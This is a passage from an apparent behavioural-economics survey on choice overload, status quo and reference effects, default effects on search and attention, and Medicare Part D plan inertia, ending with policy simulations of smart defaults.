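| Kept the status quo only on the short menu | 4 |
| Chose a dominated lottery on the long menu | 4 |

Nineteen people showed overload and four showed the opposite. If people had been choosing at random between the two good lotteries, the two kinds of inconsistency should have been equally common, and the data reject that at the 1 percent level. The 29 percent figure for overload probably understates the tendency, because some of the 39 consistent people kept the status quo on both menus, and someone who keeps it on a short menu can't show overload on a long one.

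Other evidence for overload is mixed. In the best-known study, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery with either 6 or 24 jams. Of the shoppers who stopped at the table, 30 percent bought a jam when there were 6 and only 3 percent when there were 24. If buying nothing is the default, these shoppers were more likely to stay with it when there were more jams. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, practically zero. An attempt to repeat the jam study in a German supermarket had found no overload. Published studies reported somewhat more overload than unpublished ones, and people with expertise or clear prior preferences tended to do better with more options.

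Results vary widely around the average, more than chance would easily produce. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015), a later meta-analysis of 99 observations covering 7,202 people, found that overload is more likely when the decision is difficult (for example, because time is short), when the options are hard to compare, when people are unsure what they want, and when they are not committed to choosing anything. Even a short menu may put people off. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a large field experiment suggests that two items is the best number for turning motivated browsers into buyers.

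Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that the usual test misses much of the effect. It detects overload only when the default's share rises as the menu grows, but a longer menu should reduce that share because more people should find something they like. Suppose each shopper has a 2 percent chance of wanting any given jam, independently of the others. About 11 percent would then buy from a table of 6 and 38 percent from a table of 24. If only 20 percent bought from the larger table, many shoppers would have given up, yet the usual test would find no overload because sales rose.

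The jam calculation assumes that tastes for different jams are unrelated, but another of their examples does not. Suppose that each of three products attracts 20 percent of customers when a shop sells it alone, and that any two together attract 40 percent. Then no customer wants more than one of them, so all three together should attract 60 percent. If they attract 50 percent, some customers bought nothing because the shop offered more products, even though it sells more than with any shorter menu.

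They applied this reasoning to choices that 1,832 people made online. The default was worth $3.50. The 12 alternatives were sums spelled out in words, such as "two plus six minus four minus three", and only two were worth more than the default. Each person chose once from all 13 options and nine times from menus that contained the default and one or two alternatives. People kept the default 22 percent of the time on the long menu and an average of 71 percent of the time on the short ones.

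Those figures look like the opposite of overload because most of the short menus contained nothing better than the default. When a short menu did contain something better, people often kept the default less than they did on the long menu. On five of the 78 short menus, the default's share was significantly lower even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. A researcher who had picked one short menu at random would have detected overload only 19 percent of the time. Overload also seemed to begin with menus of just three options, where people kept the default more often than their choices from two-option menus could explain.

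Dean, Ravindran and Stoye found no choice overload when they applied their tests to an experiment by Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in which people chose from every possible menu of six lotteries and a default. This may be because the default was plainly worse than the lotteries.

Overload rules out loss aversion, constraint sets and attribute weights as complete explanations, but it does not alone show that people failed to notice something. They might have seen a long menu and refused to engage with it. To test this, de Lara and Dean (2025), in *Rational Choice Overload*, hid the alternatives, again written as sums, behind a button that revealed them one at a time in a fixed order. The table covers menus in the main treatment (307 people) that contained something better than the default.

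| Options on the menu | Kept the default | Never started searching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 2% |
| 11 | 38% | 7% |
| 16 | 41% | 5% |
| 21 | 44% | 5% |

Longer menus raised the share who kept the default by about 32 percentage points, but the share who never began searching rose by only 4. Most overloaded people started looking and stopped before they reached anything better. A limited consideration set would produce this pattern, which leaves little for decision avoidance to explain in this experiment.

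Stopping early can also be sensible. A person who knows how good the options usually are, and needs the same effort to inspect each one, should stop early only when she has found something good enough. De Lara and Dean prove that such a person never shows overload. But a sensible person may still show overload if searching becomes more tiring as she goes on, or if several poor options lead her to think that the rest are poor too. De Lara and Dean found evidence of both.

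In all of these experiments, the menu grew while the default stayed the same. They therefore show that attention is limited, and that people are more likely to choose a default they already know about when they stop looking. They do not show that having a default changes how people search. Overload also occurs most reliably when an option's value takes effort to work out. Choosing from a list of pension funds is more like choosing among the sums than choosing between a mug and a chocolate bar.

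### Moving between two other options

In *Understanding the Reference Effect*, Masatlioglu and Uler (2013) tested for reversals by giving people a starting bundle of goods that nobody should want to keep. They found that the starting bundle affected choices when only one of the two alternatives dominated it, meaning that the alternative was at least as good in every respect and better in some. When both alternatives dominated it, they found no effect.

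Suppose basket A holds 6 apples and 5 oranges, basket B holds 3 apples and 9 oranges, and each fruit is worth 1. Someone with no starting point chooses B, which is worth 12, over A, which is worth 11. If she instead starts with 5 apples and 2 oranges, only A dominates her starting point. If she starts with 2 apples and 1 orange, both baskets dominate it.

| Model | From 5 apples and 2 oranges | From 2 apples and 1 orange |
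|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, λ = 2 | A (4 against 3) | B (9 against 8) |
| Constraint: never accept less of either fruit | A (B is ruled out) | B |
| Each fruit's weight equals the number she starts with | A (40 against 33) | A (17 against 15) |
| Starting basket always noticed, attention otherwise complete | B | B |

Loss aversion and the constraint match the pattern Masatlioglu and Uler found. The simplest attention model can't produce the effect of the first starting basket. Attribute weighting, at least with weights this strong, predicts an effect of the second basket that did not appear.

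The match with loss aversion gives the model only limited support, because the model can also predict an effect when both alternatives dominate the starting point. Suppose each further fruit gained matters less, so that gaining *n* apples or *n* oranges is worth √*n*. Someone who starts with nothing would then take B (worth 4.73, against 4.69 for A), but someone who starts with 2 apples and 1 orange would take A (worth 4, against 3.83 for B). Masatlioglu and Uler concluded that some existing models were mostly consistent with their data but ruled out too little, and that none made the specific predictions the data suggested.

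The attraction effect, seen earlier with the laptops, can also produce the same shift even if nobody owns the poor option. Masatlioglu and Uler say that they separated it from the effect of the reference point. Dean and colleagues still thought that the results might partly reflect what was on the menu, and ran a second experiment that kept the menu the same.

The menu had three options:

- $6 for sure;
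- a mild lottery that paid $4 or $9 with equal chances;
- a risky lottery that paid $4 with an 80 percent chance and $20 otherwise.

Of the 23 people who chose with no status quo, 4 (17 percent) took the risky lottery, compared with 16 (50 percent) of the 32 others who had the mild lottery as their status quo. The difference is significant at the 2 percent level.

If having a status quo only made people more likely to choose it, the risky lottery could not have become more popular, whatever the mix of tastes. The result counts against both the simplest attention model and decision avoidance. However, it comes from only 55 people, and the groups differed in more than their status quo. People with a status quo had just chosen it over two poor lotteries on an earlier screen, which may have made a gamble look more attractive.

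### Three readings of the lottery result

Dean and colleagues attribute the result to a constraint set. Suppose a person ranks the sure $6 above the risky lottery and the risky lottery above the mild one, but won't give up the mild lottery for the sure $6. If the mild lottery becomes her status quo, her choice changes from the sure $6 to the risky lottery.

A simple rule could produce this. Suppose she scores each option by adding its best prize to eight times its worst prize. The sure $6 scores 54, the risky lottery 52 and the mild one 41. Suppose she also refuses any option with a lower best prize or a lower worst prize than she already has. If she has the mild lottery, she rejects the sure $6 because the mild lottery's best prize is $9. She can still choose the risky lottery, which has the same worst prize as the mild one and a higher best prize.

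A risky reference point in the utility function could have the same effect. Kőszegi and Rabin argued in 2007 that someone who already expects risk minds taking it less, because a sure sum may also disappoint her. Suppose that, in their model with η = 1, λ = 2.6 and money counted at face value, a person with no status quo compares everything with $6, the most she can be sure of getting.

| Reference point | Sure $6 | Mild lottery | Risky lottery | She takes |
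|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 for sure | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 | the sure $6 |
| the mild lottery | 3.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 | the risky lottery |

When the mild lottery is her reference point, the sure $6 is a gain of 2 half the time and a loss of 3 half the time, and she feels the loss more. These numbers produce the switch only if λ is between about 2.5 and 2.9. With a smaller λ, she takes the risky lottery from either starting point, and with a larger one she keeps the mild lottery. The theory also requires that she expected to keep the mild lottery, but subjects who had been through several rounds knew a second screen was coming.

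Attention could also explain the choice. Someone who has just picked a lottery may look for other lotteries and overlook the sure sum, much as a vegetarian default leads the traveller to think of vegetarian dishes. This is less plausible here, because she had only three options on a screen. Or she may have considered all three but focused more on top prizes, and so given them more weight, because her status quo had one of $9.

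### Choices that would separate them

An experimenter could start by giving someone the mild lottery and offering only the sure $6 in exchange. If a constraint blocks the $6, she keeps the lottery. She also keeps it in the worked example with a risky reference point, where the lottery is worth 4.5 and the $6 only 3.1. But if she prefers the $6 and had overlooked it on the longer menu, she should now take it, since it is the only alternative. If her status quo instead changes how she weights attributes, the prediction depends on how strongly it shifts those weights.

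Telling a constraint from a change in utility requires a starting point that the person would leave for either alternative. In the fruit basket example, 5 apples and 2 oranges is such a starting point. From there, the loss-averse person would accept B if it were the only offer, because B is worth 3 to her and staying is worth 0, but she takes A when offered both baskets. A person with a constraint set who prefers B when she has no starting point cannot choose this way. If she accepts B on its own, her constraint allows it, so she must also take B when A is available. The stricter person in the table, who never accepts less of either fruit, would refuse B on its own.

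Steered attention could produce the same choices as loss aversion here, because someone might notice B when it is the only offer but see only A when both are available. To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenter could keep the same starting basket and add a dozen baskets that are worse than it in every respect. The loss-averse person still takes A, but someone whose attention is limited may overlook A too and keep the fruit she started with.

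## How defaults and past choices affect search

The overload experiments don't show whether having a default changes how hard people look for something better. The saver who stopped reading before she reached fund *x* might have read on without a default fund. But a default could also make people search longer, by giving them an option to improve on.

### A default that people cannot keep

Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2025), in *Choosing to search*, gave people recruited online 20 problems with ten options each. Each option was a string of 50 symbols, a mix of # and %, worth one unit (10 cents) per #. Values averaged 20 units, with a standard deviation of 8. Participants could read a string in full only while the cursor was on it, and they had two minutes to choose. One problem, drawn at random, determined their pay.

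There were three treatments:

- With no default, participants went straight to the ten options.
- With a default they could refuse, they first saw an offer worth 14. If they took it, they skipped the ten options. If they refused it, they saw the options but lost the offer.
- With a default removed at random, they saw the same offer, and then a draw gave them either the 14 or the ten options, with equal chances.

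People searching the ten options could no longer get the default of 14, so under standard theory it should not affect how they search. When a random draw removes the default, the people who search should have the same average ability as those who never had a default. Any difference between these two groups is therefore a reference effect, caused by knowing about the default. People who search after refusing the default may differ in ability from those who lose it by chance, because anyone who finds counting symbols slow or tiresome can take the 14 instead. Comparing these groups measures self-selection.

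Chadd and colleagues derived their predictions from a form of gain-loss utility with the default, worth 14, as the reference point. An option worth *x* has utility *x* + γ(*x* − 14) if it beats the default and *x* − β(14 − *x*) if it falls short, where β is at least as large as γ. Looking at another option takes some effort, so a person should keep looking until her best option so far reaches the cutoff where the expected benefit of one more look equals the effort.

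Suppose the search cost is 0.5 per look and γ is 1, so that each unit above the default counts double. With no default, she should stop once she has found an option worth about 29. With the default in mind, another look is worth twice as much for the same search cost, so she should hold out for about 32. Here the reference point changes her utility, which makes her inspect more options.

| | No default | Default removed at random | Default refused |
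|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 65 | 147 | 55 |
| Chose the best option | 68.8% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Average time per problem | 23.7 seconds | 31.2 seconds | 26.6 seconds |

The last column covers the people who refused the default in all 20 problems, out of the 92 who had that choice. They found the best option significantly more often, and in less time, than people who lost the default by chance, which suggests that the better searchers chose to search.

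The reference effect is less clear. People who lost the default by chance found the best option only slightly more often than people who never had a default, and the difference was not significant. They spent about a third longer on each problem, and when they missed the best option, they tended to pick a better one than people without a default did. They had only about half as many problems to search, so they may have been less tired. But tiredness is a less likely explanation because, within that group, those who happened to get more problems to search spent longer on each. It is harder to rule out that the 14 served only as a benchmark, with no feeling of gain or loss.

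Chadd and colleagues withdrew the default so that they could tell who had searched. But a pension saver can look through the list and still keep her fund, so she has less reason to search than their participants did.

### Accepting a good default without looking

When the default is better, people have less to gain from looking into their options, so they may not look at all. Caplin and Martin (2012) call this the drop-out effect in *Defaults and Attention*. In a simplified version of their example, an employee has two options, one of which suits her. The default suits her with probability 2/3 if her employer picks it carefully and 1/2 if her employer picks it at random. If she looks into the options, she gets one or two clues, each correct with probability 3/4.

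| | Chance of the right option without looking | Chance after looking | Benefit of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default picked at random | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Default picked carefully | 67% | 78% | 11 points |

Suppose avoiding the effort of looking is worth 15 points to her. If the employer picked the default at random, she looks and gets the right option 75 percent of the time. If the employer picked it carefully, she doesn't look and gets the right option 67 percent of the time. She chooses the right option less often with the better default, but she is still better off, because 75 minus the 15 points of effort is 60, which is less than 67.

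Caplin and Martin had 53 students at New York University choose among three options in each of 36 rounds. Each option was a sum of twenty numbers written out in words, and the computer preselected the first. The students knew whether the preselected option had a 33, 40 or 50 percent chance of being the best. In each round that counted for pay, they earned $8 for the best option and $4 for any other.

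Caplin and Martin used decision time to measure attention. Students who took nine seconds or more did better than if they had always kept the default, so the researchers counted anyone who took eight seconds or less as inattentive.

| Chance that the default was best | Inattentive rounds | Inattentive rounds in which they kept the default | Found the best option, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 31% | 55% | 55% |
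| 40% | 38% | 83% | 55% |
| 50% | 49% | 95% | 58% |

Raising the quality of the default from 33 to 50 percent raised the quality of choices by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. If the students had paid attention as often with the 50 percent default as they did with the 33 percent default, and nothing else had changed, they would have found the best option about 61 percent of the time.

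In a second experiment with 42 students, the computer preselected nothing. Those students were inattentive in 24 percent of rounds, compared with 31 percent when the computer preselected an option that was no more likely than the others to be best. Both situations give students the same information, so Caplin and Martin's model cannot explain why the default reduced attention.

### Effort, advice and felt loss

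People may keep a default to save effort. *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* lists two other reasons: they may take the default as a recommendation, or they may feel that switching means losing it. According to *Framing the Default*, a meta-analysis of published studies found a large average default effect of 0.68 standard deviations. This average combines the effects of all three causes.

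In 2011, Isaac Dinner and colleagues tried to separate the causes of default effects, using a choice between an energy-saving light bulb and a cheaper conventional one. People's thoughts tended to favour whichever bulb was the default. Changing the order in which people thought about the two bulbs could produce a similar effect without a default. This fits query theory, in which a person's starting point determines which reasons come to mind first.

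Nikhil Dhingra and colleagues (2012) ruled out inattention in an experiment on giving money away, and the default still changed people's gifts by up to 17 percent of the sum they had to divide. People failing to notice the alternatives therefore cannot fully explain default effects, at least when they have no settled idea of how much they want to give.

Steffen Altmann, Armin Falk and Andreas Grunewald tested whether people read defaults as advice by having one participant set a default for another. People followed the default more when the setter's interests were closer to their own. A feeling of loss from giving up the default would not depend on who set it or why, so people must have been drawing conclusions from it. That is sensible when the setter knows more and means well.

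### Drug plans that people never compare

Unlike laboratory participants, people with an insurance plan may forget that they have a choice. Americans aged 65 and over, and some younger people with disabilities, can get subsidised drug insurance through Medicare Part D, a public programme. Private insurers run the plans, which differ in price and in the drugs they cover. Members can change plans once a year, and most who do nothing stay in the same plan.

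But for some members with low incomes, doing nothing can mean moving to a different plan. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, used this feature to separate the default from the plan a person already has. Each year insurers submit bids, and the government bases its subsidy on their average. Low-income members the government placed in a plan stay there by default if the plan's bid is below the subsidy. If the bid is above the subsidy, the government moves them to a randomly chosen plan unless they object. Insurers do not know the subsidy when they bid, so members of plans with bids just above and just below it should be alike.

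In the 2021 working paper, the share of members who changed plans rose from almost zero below the line to 97 percent above it. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate that 96 percent of people follow a default when it changes. Most did not keep their old plan even when keeping it would have cost them only about $2 a month.

This is strong evidence against the idea that members stay in a plan because leaving would feel like a loss or because learning a new one is a burden. If either were true, many would have objected to the move. Loss aversion could still explain their behavior if the new default had become their reference point, but anyone who compared the two plans would have found large differences. Members whom the government moved spent 6.4 percent less on drugs afterwards, and those whose new plan covered few of their drugs spent 12.6 percent less.

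Even so, people with badly matched defaults were hardly more likely to choose for themselves. The rate of active choice differed by only 2.3 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched defaults, and it was below 10 percent whatever the default. Caplin and Martin's students, by contrast, were more attentive when the default was worse. The students knew how good the default was likely to be, whereas Medicare members have to check the plan's list of drugs to find out, so those who don't check can't respond to a bad match.

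When an insurer closes a plan, everyone in it gets a new default. Among members who had once picked the closed plan themselves, 25.6 percent made an active choice again, compared with 7.7 percent of those who had ended up in it by default. Some people are therefore more attentive than others, but most of those who had chosen once accepted the new default. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues fitted a simple model to these figures and estimated that two thirds of the variation in attention came from passing shocks, which make the same person attentive in one year and not in another. Age, health and other facts in Medicare's records explained only about 3 percent.

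### Inattention or the cost of switching

Among 79,286 members who paid the full price in 2008 and 2009, 93.7 percent also kept the previous year's plan. Because that plan was also their default, the share who stayed can't be used to separate the effect of the past choice from the effect of the default. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses price changes instead.

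Someone who compares every plan cares only about the price differences between them, so a $100 rise in the price of her own plan should make her as likely to leave as a $100 cut in the price of every rival. Someone who isn't comparing plans will not notice the cut, but the rise may prompt her to look.

| Price change | Members who compare | Share of those who then switch | Share of all members who switch |
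|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Rival $100 cheaper | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Own plan $100 dearer | 30% | 60% | 18% |

An economist sees only the last column. If everyone compared plans, the last two figures would be equal. Instead the ratio of 18 to 12 shows that raising the price of the default increased the number of people who compared by half. In the general version, let μ be the probability that a person compares, *p*₀ and *p*ⱼ the prices of the default and of rival *j*, and *s*₀ and *s*ⱼ the shares of people who choose them. Then

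∂ log *μ* / ∂*p*₀ = (∂*s*ⱼ/∂*p*₀ − ∂*s*₀/∂*p*ⱼ) / *s*ⱼ.

This gives only the proportional change in μ. To find its level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl must assume either that everyone would compare if the default became expensive enough, or that μ follows a particular curve. They tested the method in a laboratory experiment where they knew which of ten goods each person could choose from. Using only the choices, the method recovered how often each good had been available.

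In the Medicare data, members' decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to rival plans' premiums. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that only about 15 percent of members considered any plan other than their own in a given year, and that those members looked at an average of about seven plans out of about twelve. If a model assumes that everyone compares every plan, it takes a switching cost of $1,224 to explain why so few people switch, although the average annual premium was only $415. Allowing for inattention lowers the switching cost to $287.

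Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2021), in *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, separated the two causes differently. They assumed that events in the past year, such as a rise in the member's premium, affect whether she pays attention, while the coming year's costs affect which plan she then picks. They also looked at people who had no default because they were new to the programme or their plan had closed. These people had to choose, so their choices show what members prefer when paying attention.

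In a 2019 draft, Heiss and colleagues estimate that 32 percent of members with a default pay attention in a given year. A $100 rise in the premium increases that share by about 10 percentage points. Developing an illness that needs expensive drugs hardly changes it, although that is when a better plan would help most. Attention also varies with acuity, their term for a person's ability and willingness to choose carefully. The typical member in the lowest tenth for acuity has a 12 percent chance of paying attention, compared with more than 50 percent in the highest tenth.

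Switching costs remain in this model too. Members who are paying attention are about 30 percentage points more likely to choose the default than an otherwise identical plan. Among all members the difference is 76 points. Switching costs are close to zero for people with high acuity and very large for those with low acuity.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the assumption that past changes affect only attention and rejected it, although models that made the assumption gave similar rates of attention. Both methods also treat a strong reaction to a rise in one's own premium as a sign that the person has started paying attention, but loss aversion can produce the same reaction in someone who has compared every plan. If she measures prices against what she paid last year, with a λ of 2, a $100 rise hurts her as much as a $200 price cut elsewhere would please her. The two studies may therefore count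 some loss aversion as inattention. The experiment with changed defaults avoids this problem because it does not rely on reactions to prices. It also suggests widespread inattention, though among poorer members whose premiums the government subsidises.

### Buying the same brand again

People may also repeat a choice because they still like it. Suppose half of all shoppers buy brand A on 90 percent of their trips and the other half buy it on 10 percent, with no trip affecting the next. Brand A's share is then 50 percent overall, but 82 percent among shoppers who bought it last time. The last purchase predicts the next one well without affecting it, which economists call spurious state dependence.

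Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi (2010) used household purchase records for margarine and refrigerated orange juice to test whether past purchases affect later choices. They let tastes differ across households in very flexible ways and still found that buying a brand made a household more likely to buy it again. The effect disappeared when they randomly shuffled the order of each household's purchases. If it had only reflected fixed differences in taste, shuffling would not have removed it.

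They then considered why the last purchase mattered. If shoppers stayed with a brand to avoid searching, a prominent display of other brands should weaken the habit. If they were still learning which brand they liked, the habit should change with experience. The data fitted loyalty better than either account. Under loyalty, buying a brand raises its value to the buyer, much as a switching cost would. This supports the view that past choices change what people value, in a setting where shoppers see the alternatives side by side on a shelf every week.

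In drug insurance, the government's random assignment of plans rules out lasting taste more directly. A computer picks a plan for each new low-income member, and 84 percent accept it. Five years later, nearly two thirds of those who accept have still made no active choice, and they cannot all have been assigned the plan they liked best. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also followed low-income members who had been moved between plans and later lost their subsidy. Many went back to their original plan, which suggests that paperwork was not a major obstacle. They were no more likely than others to pick a different plan from the same insurer, so a lasting taste for the brand was not the reason either.

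People's previous choices therefore seem to matter in both markets, but for different reasons. A household that buys the same margarine again has probably seen the other brands, while a member who keeps the same drug plan probably did not look at the alternatives.

### Choosing a default for other people

If people keep an option because they have a lasting taste for it, there is nothing to correct, and a new default mainly gives them the trouble of switching back. If they have sensibly decided that looking is not worth the effort, a well-chosen default helps them. In Caplin and Martin's model it always does, even when choices get worse, because the effort people save outweighs the loss in quality. Judging the policy by choices alone could therefore make it look like a failure. Ignoring effort could also make Chadd and colleagues' default look better than it was, since people who found better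 options also worked longer, and the researchers did not measure how burdensome that work was.

When people read a default as advice, whoever sets it is advising them, intentionally or not. For example, an employer who picks a low default savings rate for administrative convenience may persuade employees that the rate is enough.

Felt losses are harder to judge. If leaving fund *r* would hurt the saver for years, she may be right to keep it, but if the feeling would fade within a month, she is giving up years of better returns to avoid brief discomfort. Her choice looks the same in both cases, so a policymaker would need evidence on how she feels after switching funds.

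Economists have made two opposite proposals for people who don't search. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend defaults that suit people as well as possible. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues showed in 2009 that when people procrastinate, a deliberately unsuitable default can be better because it pushes them to choose. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues point out that which is better depends on how many people a worse default prompts to choose. Suppose a worse default costs each passive member $100 a year and 90 in every 100 stay passive. Even if the whole difference of 2.3 percentage points were a response to the worse default, each person it prompted to choose would have to gain about $3,900 to make up for the harm to the rest.

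Another possibility is to make everyone choose. In simulations by Heiss and colleagues, forcing all members to pay attention cut overspending (the extra cost compared with the cheapest plan for a person's drugs) by almost 10 percent. The reduction was about 22 percent for members with high acuity and zero for those with low acuity. *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans?* suggests other remedies, including fewer plans, a choice every five years instead of every year, and advisers whom members trust.

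Abaluck and Adams-Prassl simulated a "smart default", an idea that Benjamin Handel and Jonathan Kolstad proposed in 2015. The government would move members to the cheapest available plan and let them move back. If everyone were already comparing plans, all of them would return to their old plan and the policy would have no effect. At the estimated level of inattention, about 96 percent of those moved would stay in the new plan. Their average saving would be about $286, almost the same as the estimated cost of getting used to a new plan, so the policy's benefit would depend on whom the government moves.

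| Whom the government moves | Share of members moved | Average gain per member | Average gain if the move makes everyone it affects pay attention, at a cost of $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone not already in the cheapest plan | 89% | $46 | −$101 |
| Only those who would save more than the switching cost | 24% | $114 | $42 |

The selective policy is better on both measures, and the members it moves gain $479 each on average. But this depends on the estimated switching cost of $287. If the true cost were $1,224, as the model without inattention implies, the government would be moving many people who would lose from the switch.

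These simulations also hold the insurers' plans and prices fixed. If offering the cheapest plan brought an insurer thousands of members who would never look at the alternatives, it might lower the plan's quality to cut the premium. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl therefore tried a version that moves people only to plans with quality ratings in the top quarter. The average gain was slightly smaller because those plans cost more.
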